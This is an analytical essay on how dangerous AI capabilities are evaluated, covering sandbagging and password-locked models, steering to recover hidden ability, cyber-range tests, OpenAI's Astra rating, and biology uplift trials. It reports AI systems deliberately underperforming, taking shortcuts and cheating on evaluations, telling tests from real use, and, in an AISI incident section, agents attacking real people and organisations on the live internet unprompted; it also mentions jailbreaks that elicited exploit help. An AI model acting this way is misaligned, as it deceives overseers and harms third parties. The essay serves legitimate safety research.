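When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, for dangerous capabilities, it had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for leftover refusals and deliberate underperformance, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This check takes little effort, and anyone who reports a low score could publish the number of refusals beside it. Deliberate underperformance is harder to recognise because it can look like an honest mistake. Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that a model may also perform worse when it recognises a test, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps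 in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Switching off safeguards makes testing more dangerous, and the precautions this requires can lower a model's score. Ryan reports that after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. That seems sensible, but a real attacker would have internet access, so a model that fails a test without it might succeed in a real attack.

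Further training on the task, known as fine-tuning, can remove refusals, misunderstandings and even deliberate underperformance. Testers either show the model examples of good work or reward its correct answers. But the training may also teach the model something it couldn't do before. If attackers have the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, they can train it too, so an ability that a little training supplies is a real danger. Attackers who have only a chat window can't do this, so a result from a fine-tuned model may overstate what they could get the model to do.

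Fine-tuning can't replace the other methods because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools, agent software or a much larger training run.

### How scoring changes the level

Evaluators who use the same elicitation can report different levels of ability because they score the attempts differently. One reason is that models sometimes find a shortcut to a passing score. Business Standard lists this among the problems in Anthropic's paper and notes that it can happen when the testing environment exposes the answers.

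Suppose a model attempts 40 hacking tasks. It solves 20 as intended, passes 8 by a shortcut and fails 12. Its success rate is 70 per cent if shortcuts count as successes, 50 per cent if they count as failures, and 62.5 per cent if the evaluator leaves those 8 tasks out.

None of these is clearly the right figure. Counting the shortcut as a failure understates the model's ability if finding it took real hacking skill, which it may have. If the shortcut was a file of answers that no real target would contain, counting it as a success overstates that ability. Leaving the tasks out gives a fair figure only if they were about as hard for the model as the others. The model would cross a 60 per cent capability threshold under two of the rules but not the third, so the evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the results, and should preferably report all three figures.

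According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on the order of the answer options.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

To find out how much ability these methods miss, researchers can hide an ability themselves and see how much of it testers recover.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained capable models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance of these password-locked models by fine-tuning them without the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

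On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the training must mostly have uncovered an ability the model already had. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models surpassed it but often performed well below their level with the password, no matter how many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because the company had fine-tuned the model for those tests on examples from an earlier Claude. The problem is worse for abilities the testers lack, because then nobody can write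 a good example.

Rewarding correct answers requires no examples, but it works only if the model sometimes answers correctly. This method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. It worked less well in mathematics, because the weakest model was so bad that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution. A red team that can grade an attack plan but not write one would face the same difficulty.

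Greenblatt and colleagues considered their models a poor test of prompting because they hadn't tried to make them resist jailbreaks. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) directly compared prompting with fine-tuning and with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. It found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering failed, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). For programming, only fine-tuning worked.

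Le and colleagues then showed that a different form of steering does work on many of these models. They measured success as the share of the hidden performance recovered:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score while hiding) / (full score − score while hiding).

If a model scores 90 per cent with the password, 30 per cent without it and 84 per cent after elicitation, elicitation has recovered 54 of the 60 lost percentage points, or 90 per cent.

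Their method, reference-grafting, starts with about 40 pairs of runs, in which the model answers honestly in one and holds back in the other. The average difference in internal activity between the two gives a direction, v. During a new run, the method replaces the activity h at a few chosen layers of the model with

h − (h·v)v + t\*v,

where h·v is the current amount of activity along v, and t\* is the amount in the honest runs. Everything else in h stays the same.

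| How the researchers hid the ability | Recovery with grafting |
|---|---|
| A prompt telling the model to answer wrongly (five models) | 24 to 100% |
| A password lock (eleven models) | 94 to 101% |
| A password lock, in three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released | 44, 94 and 99% |
| Reward-based training (three model families) | 95 to 101% |
| Circuit-breaking, a safeguard that keeps disrupting the model's internal activity | None |

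On the eleven password-locked models, which answered multiple-choice questions, grafting did as well as fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the models, a method earlier researchers had proposed, failed on all of them. Grafting also leaves the weights unchanged and barely affects a model that is already answering honestly, so it is unlikely to work by teaching the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) similarly reports that switching off selected parts of models that were holding back led them to show more of their ability, but hardly changed their performance under honest conditions.

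Testers who give up on elicitation early may miss a capability that the model has. In a small model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until they had moved the internal activity roughly 60 per cent of the way to its honest value, and then rose steeply. A tester who had moved it only a third of the way would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the model lacked the capability.

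The comparison with fine-tuning makes grafting look better than it is, however, because the honest runs for the password-locked models came from entering the password, which Greenblatt and colleagues had chosen not to use. A tester who had the password could type it in instead of grafting. The direction also depended on how the researchers had hidden the ability, so one learned from a model that hid its ability because of a prompt didn't work on a password-locked model. It did carry over between subjects. A direction learned from school science questions also brought out hidden answers about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Grafting could therefore help a tester who has honest runs on harmless questions but no good examples of the dangerous task.

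All these methods require access to the model's internals, so usually only the developer can use them. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that fine-tuning already brings out hidden abilities when that access is available. Outside red teams that have only the released product can't use these methods or fine-tuning.

Abilities that researchers hide are probably easier to recover than ones that testers overlook. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the tasks before locking them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. In the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who were allowed to train the five models still misjudged three of them.

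If a model still fails at a short task after fine-tuning on good examples, it probably lacks the ability. The evidence doesn't cover an intrusion that takes hours, because the hidden abilities in Greenblatt's and Le's experiments were answering questions, solving mathematics problems and writing or criticising short programs.

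## Testing one hazard by having the model do the task: cyber attack

To test whether a model can carry out an intrusion that takes hours, evaluators usually build a simulated network and let the model attack it. The attack doesn't harm a real network's owner, and the outcome is easier to judge than a written plan because evaluators can check whether the model took control. Cyber attack is therefore probably the dangerous capability that evaluators can test most directly.

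### Building the test

Evaluators start with a threat model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophes that OpenAI wants its cyber safeguards to prevent: a self-spreading exploit in a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial controls, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI assesses how much the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

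The next task is to identify the steps an attack requires. In an attack on a company's network, someone has to survey the machines, get into one, find passwords, move to other machines and take over the server that manages every account. If neither the model nor the attacker can do one of these steps, the attack fails. A clear failure at a necessary step can therefore be evidence that the whole attack would fail, but success at one step is little evidence of success at the others.

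Evaluators then need tasks for the steps, which they can test separately or in sequence. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three stages of misuse separately. It assumed an attacker who has a general scientific education but no expertise, and who can only send messages to a commercial model. For each of 12 models, it measured knowledge of chemical and biological hazards, resistance to persistent pressure, and how usable the answers were once the model complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when they finally complied. A small cyber trial with three models showed the same mismatch between knowledge and resistance.

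So a score for one stage is a poor guide to the others. Jin and colleagues count getting past the safeguards as part of a model's "dangerous capability", which mixes what the model can do with what its developer lets it do. Readers can still tell these apart because the three scores are kept separate. The framework also leaves out long stretches of independent work, which make up most of a network attack.

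The remaining choices concern elicitation, scoring and the threshold. Evaluators give the model tools and a generous budget, and switch off safeguards so that a refusal isn't mistaken for inability. They define success and estimate how long a skilled person would need, to show roughly how big the task is. Finally, they compare the result with a capability threshold. Someone has to set this threshold before the results come in, because otherwise the evaluator could adjust it to fit them.

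### The Last Ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. It began with chat-based probing and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

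Even expert challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

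Mythos Preview's higher average comes mostly from the three runs it finished. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps, so the seven unfinished runs averaged only about 18, barely more than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview differed mainly in that it sometimes got past the hard part and then completed every step.

A later version finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This may not be a real improvement, because ten runs are very few. If two versions each had a 45 per cent chance of finishing a run, their totals over ten runs would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Yet only the later version would have crossed a regulatory threshold of 5 runs in 10. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks.

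### What a completed run proves

Suppose a red team has shown, in separate conversations, that a model can do each of the 32 steps nine times out of ten. If the steps were independent and the model had one try at each, it would finish the whole attack in about 3 per cent of its runs (0.9³²). To finish 3 runs in 10, it would have to succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time. In the real simulation the steps differ in difficulty and the model can try again, so these figures only illustrate how much a small failure rate at each step lowers the chance of finishing the attack.

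A list of successful attacks also leaves out the work between the steps. In a chat, the tester usually decides what to ask next, carries a password from one conversation to another and notices when an answer is wrong. A model that finishes the simulation has done all of this itself. It has also managed every step in a single run. That is a much stronger result than having managed each step at some point, which is all the list shows, and it is the result that matters to the network's owner.

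Barnett and Thiergart caution that it isn't clear how well an ability shown in one setting carries over to another, and that statistical predictions hold only for tasks drawn from the same set. Ten runs on "The Last Ones", which is a single network, help to estimate how often the model would take over that network again. But a different network of the same size might have its security gap in a place where the model never looks, and the attack could then fail.

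The human comparison is also limited, because twenty hours is an estimate of how long the job would take a person, and nobody compared novices with and without the model. The result shows what the model can do once someone has given it a target, but not how much it adds to what a particular attacker could already do.

### What the simulation leaves out

Many companies have staff and software that watch for intruders. The simulated network "The Last Ones" has neither, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks on its own once it has access to them, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones is uncertain. This is about as much as the evidence supports. AISI plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real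 time.

Some features of the test make the model look weaker than it is. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising when the budget ran out. AISI later found that raising token budgets changes both how hard a task agents can solve and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the test hardly measured its ability to attack industrial equipment, and the failure didn't prove that it lacked that ability. Within weeks, the later version finished this range as well, according to The Decoder.

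Once models can complete a test, it no longer shows which is more capable. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's tests, and OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag challenges for the same reason. Until that happens, a fixed test is useful for comparing models because they all face the same tasks. In July 2026, for example, AISI estimated that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Jailbreaks that were each developed against a different model's safeguards couldn't support that kind of comparison.

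### The decision about GPT-6 Astra

AISI measured Mythos Preview without setting a threshold. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra shows what happens when there is one. The company's rules put a model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's makers don't know about, of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help.
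- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

(A hardened system has extra protections against attack.)

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, citing preliminary evaluations and expert judgement. OpenAI had not yet identified the capability in Astra, but it still paused internal work with the model that didn't meet its new security requirements.

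On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went further and stated that the model meets the threshold, the first model the company has placed at this level. The wording of the threshold was the same on both dates, so it was the evidence that had changed. The table gives the main results OpenAI published then and in the system card two days later. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model, and V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages.

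| Test | Result for Astra | Why it falls short of the threshold by itself |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | The flaws were public, and Astra may have learned about them in training |
| A newer set of 20 V8 flaws, disclosed from June to August 2026 | Took full control far more often than Sol, and used two unknown flaws on the way | It covers one component of a browser |
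| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets modelled on software in OpenAI's internal systems | Broke 10, compared with 1 for Sol | Real systems have further layers of protection |
| An attack on a widely used browser, supervised by experts | A working exploit against the official release | One product |
| An attack on the core of an operating system, supervised by experts | Full control within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account | One product, and the attacker needs access to the machine first |
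| Tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol | No success against fully hardened targets |

Astra's score of 100 per cent doesn't mean that it succeeds every time, because it had five attempts at each flaw and received full marks if any of them gave it complete control. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different published flaw and used that. This shows that Astra can attack the software, but that isn't the ability the task was meant to measure. OpenAI built the newer set because of such worries about contamination, which is when test material appears in the training data.

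OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the whole investigation, and it doesn't rank the evidence. The supervised attacks probably mattered most, because they most closely matched the threshold's wording. Astra had to find unknown flaws in real, hardened products. It had the products' source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not give Astra ideas or steer its research.

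Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Had they stopped at the first success, they would have credited the model with defeating protections that were missing from the version it broke into.

One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many would be enough. Irregular's results are also evidence against Astra meeting the threshold. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. The lack of public internet access in Irregular's tests may have held the model back, or Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does. The published evidence firmly establishes that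 Astra can break into some hardened products. Whether it meets the full threshold is a judgement that outsiders can't check closely, because OpenAI is withholding the names of the products while their makers fix the flaws.

The judgement seems reasonable as a precaution, because OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, and a mistaken "Critical" rating would mostly cause delay and inconvenience for honest users. But the rating is a judgement and doesn't have the same standing as a measured result such as "3 of 10 runs".

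### The part red-teaming played

OpenAI names two kinds of evidence for the rating: benchmarks and assessments by experts. Red-teaming of the model appears elsewhere in the system card, under safeguards. (The supervised attacks resemble red-teaming in its older sense, but there Astra was the attacker and the browser was the target.)

The red-teaming was extensive. OpenAI estimates that running Astra for one part of the automated search took 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip). OpenAI's internal testers could often read the model's reasoning and the confidential rules behind the safeguards, and four outside companies could see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. The internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The four companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria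 for a serious one.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench when OpenAI tested it with the looser safeguards meant for approved defenders. The red team tried jailbreaks that had worked in the past and got no qualifying exploits on the same benchmark. The red team's result shows that the stricter safeguards withstood those jailbreaks, but only the test with looser safeguards showed how much ability they were blocking.

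OpenAI does combine the two kinds of testing in one case, when it rates how serious a jailbreak is. It first checks whether the jailbreak gets the model to do things the company's policies forbid. If so, it uses ExploitBench, a capability test, to measure how much of the model's skill remains. This is sensible, because a jailbreak that leaves the model too impaired to write a working exploit is a much smaller problem than one that leaves its skill intact.

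### Actions the tests were not built to measure

A score on a simulated attack records how far the model got, but not everything it did on the way. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that models were more often exploiting loopholes in evaluations and telling tests apart from real use. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI's security staff discovered a more serious problem on 28 July, when they noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation. The institute was comparing two ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that in 10 of the runs, agents had gone beyond the simulation and, without being told to, acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped the runs within about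 an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the most they could do, so the agents hadn't broken out of their test environment. The institute learned of the problem from its general security monitoring, and then had to search the records of all 122 runs to find out how far it went. A table of completed steps would not have shown the problem or its extent.

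The events show that a model can sustain a campaign against real targets without human direction, but they don't show that it can succeed, because the most serious attempts failed. They failed partly because people outside the institute were alert, and "The Last Ones" has no such people. AISI adds that several attempts nearly succeeded. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face intrusions, which also happened during a cyber evaluation, did succeed.

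The events are more informative about propensity, but they don't provide a rate. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which would give it a rate of 9 out of 43, or about 21 per cent. But most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits, and nobody had told the agents to keep their internet use to what the task required. That can't be the whole explanation, since some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

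To measure propensity, evaluators need a different kind of test, one that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave without asking it to. After its own incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and added decoy systems that the model had no legitimate reason to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the decoys for a separate study of monitoring, some of the attacks succeeded. Astra was therefore capable of attacking them but showed no inclination to do so in the tests where it was not instructed to.

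On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the outside code that other programs rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right, because OpenAI modelled its decoys on one past incident, and a model that has stopped misbehaving in that way may still misbehave in another. OpenAI had already added a note to its system card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

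AISI staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, which agents on its cyber ranges previously had by default. AISI is also building finer controls on what agents can reach over the network, and monitoring that can block actions outside the test during a run. It is adding checks that the model can solve each task in the intended way, and will design its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions.

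## Testing one hazard by measuring help to people: biological weapons

Evaluators can safely let a model take over a simulated network, but they can't test whether a chatbot helps volunteers make a pathogen, because a success could kill people. A chatbot also can't do the laboratory work, so the danger depends on how much further a person gets with its advice than without it. Evaluators therefore test models and people on safer substitute tasks, and then have to justify any conclusions they draw about making a real pathogen.

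### What the substitutes test

In the usual threat model, a person with little training wants to make a known biological weapon. They would have to learn what the work involves, plan it, obtain materials, carry out the laboratory steps, correct mistakes and use the weapon. Evaluators have four main substitutes for testing this whole process, and none covers every step.

| Substitute | Link it tests | What it leaves open |
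|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, which the model answers alone | Whether the model knows the science and can work out why a procedure failed | Whether a novice would ask the right question and recognise a good answer |
| Expert probing, in which a specialist questions the model | Whether the model's advice would get someone past the known obstacles | What a person without the specialist's knowledge would get from it |
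| Planning exercises, in which people write a plan | Planning, and working out how to obtain materials | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trials on harmless stand-ins | Hands-on work and correcting mistakes | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and how closely the stand-in resembles the real task |

Expert probing comes closest to red-teaming. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing weapon design with versions of the model that had no refusal training. Anthropic set no pass mark. The specialist reported on whether the model would help other experts develop new biological threats, and found that it gave some help in at least one place but was about as capable as an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. This is reasonable evidence that little had changed between the two models, but almost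 no evidence of how much Claude Opus 4 would help a novice, who would have asked different questions.

Knowledge questions are cheaper and easier to repeat, but the score depends on what the evaluator assumes about the user. On a set of difficult questions in creative biology, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average, because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. (An attacker with the expertise to tell would get closer to 0.81.)

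### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Evaluators measure help directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. If H is the success rate without the model and HAI the success rate with it, uplift is either the difference, HAI − H, or the ratio, HAI/H.

The ratio of success rates and the difference between them can rank hazards differently. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent on one task and from 40 to 60 per cent on another. The ratio is 3 for the first task and 1.5 for the second, but if 1,000 people try each task, the model adds 20 successes on the first and 200 on the second. The difference is the better measure for someone worried about the number of successful attackers. The ratio is more useful for comparing tests that use different units, such as accuracy and speed, and for showing how much a model changes the success rate on a task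 that hardly anyone could do before.

Both measures need a comparison group. Without one, an evaluator can measure only HAI and has to guess H, which was the problem with GAO's test of four chatbots. Random assignment matters too, because the more motivated or skilled participants might otherwise all choose the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends giving the comparison group the search engines and documents that people ordinarily have, so that the test doesn't understate what people can do without the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that anyone setting a threshold compare the model with an appropriate base case before calling an increase in risk minimal or substantial.

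*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* adds a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. This shows whether the person contributed anything beyond passing on the model's answer, and whether they made full use of the model's abilities.

The ratio has no finite value when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because H is then zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people an ability they didn't have. That is sensible if H really is zero, but a small trial can't establish this. If none of ten people succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

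Trials that measure how much a model helps people often use small groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. The comparison group and the outside graders make this much better evidence of uplift than a red-team transcript. But with so few people, one unusually able participant can shift a group's average, and a good plan doesn't show that its writer could carry it out.

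*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises the existing trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing comparison groups and methods too different for their results to be compared. It recommends trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, on the grounds that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

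Trials of hands-on laboratory work are rare. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience try a routine procedure, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. They call it a pilot study and offer lessons for designing larger studies.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger trial, with 153 people recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The first group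 could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory four hours each weekday. They received safety training but no protocols or equipment training, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together they stand in for reverse genetics, the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

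Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, which was completing the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Kept cells alive, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
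| Typical task, estimated afterwards from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The brackets give 95 per cent intervals. The best evidence that models helped comes from the task of keeping cells alive, in which the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. However, the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Excluding those who left can distort the comparison, because having a model may affect who stays. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. For these reasons, this result alone is only suggestive.

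Partial progress also suggests that models helped. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. They estimated the probability that models helped people get further at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task. Partial progress matters because a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks, and someone whom a model has helped past the first obstacles might finish in twelve.

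The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that pools the results of all five tasks and allows for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. The researchers fitted it because so few people had succeeded. They estimate that having a language model raises the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with an 85.5 per cent probability that the factor is above 1.

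The 1.42 figure applies to a single task. If success at each of three independent tasks became 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would become about 2.9 times as likely. The same statistical model estimates an uplift of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The gains don't multiply, presumably because a skilled participant tends to succeed at several tasks and the AI models helped more with some tasks than with others.

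### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine people across the two groups succeeded at the core sequence, so one or two people make a large difference. If two more people with models had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The interval is therefore wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

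Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models would complete the sequence, far more than did. The ratio of those rates, about 2.1, lies inside the interval, so the trial doesn't exclude even the relative effect it was designed to detect. Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6 per cent, the researchers calculate that they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12 per cent. They had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 per cent.

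The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives a standard 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 13 per cent for the true rate. The firmest conclusion is probably that models from mid-2025 did not enable even one in five novices to complete these tasks in eight weeks. Subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted a rate of 27 per cent.

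Whether Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be alarming. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that the lack of a statistically significant difference is not enough to claim safety, and that all the plausible effects should fall within a limit set in advance. Its example of the smallest worrying effect is a fivefold uplift. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval is well below five, but they had not set that limit before the trial, and a government might reasonably worry about a doubling.

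The result also applies only to the conditions of the trial. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the materials and the laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find, and by keeping the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry one piece of work through from beginning to end. But participants could use the models only during sessions and had no specialised software built on top of them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

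### Models that outscore virologists

Scores on written tests give a very different impression. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) measures practical skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

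Zhang and colleagues then measured how much models helped novices with this test and seven other sets of computer-based tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with only the internet and 27.7 per cent with models, while experts without models scored 22.2 per cent. These scores are low partly because an answer has to pick out every correct statement in a list. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4 per cent without models and 41.3 per cent with them, while experts scored 31.0 per cent.

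The researchers summarise the overall effect as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17, a factor of about 3.4. The written and multiple-choice results come from only ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, who alternated between working with models and without. The gap is too large to be an accident of scoring, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

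The models made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design exercise in which novices scored 58.2 per cent without them and 53.4 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues think this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. If they are right, uplift depends as much on what the comparison group has as on the model's capability. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise and some models refused to help with it.

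### How high scores and small uplift fit together

The two studies used overlapping sets of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain much of the difference between the results.

| | Virology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | 5.2% |
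| Ratio | 5.4 | 0.79 |

Chance can't easily explain it either, because 5.4 is about twice the upper end of the interval from the laboratory. Answering questions about an experiment and doing one seem to be different abilities, and models of that generation helped much more with the questions.

Part of the reason is that novices do not get all the help a model can give. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices using them scored 25.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices sometimes trusted the models too little. Such tests also give the model a clear description of the problem, written by specialists in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not know that there is a problem.

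Some knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, is hard to put into words. A video can show it, whereas a chatbot mostly describes it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, although pictures might have helped with this kind of knowledge.

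The models gave step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they also made important mistakes, often proposing the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped.

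Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between access and success. It is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because people who are struggling probably ask more questions.

Companies release new models faster than anyone can run trials like this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore proposes predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with an equation of the form

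U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where each BM is a score and researchers estimate each β from earlier trials. That would save a great deal of time, but for laboratory work they would need several trials with different models, and Hong and colleagues' trial supplies one imprecise value. The same paper suggests checking how well one harmless task predicts performance on another before using it as a stand-in. This would help too, although researchers can check such predictions only among tasks they are allowed to run.

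### Protecting Claude Opus 4 without a finding

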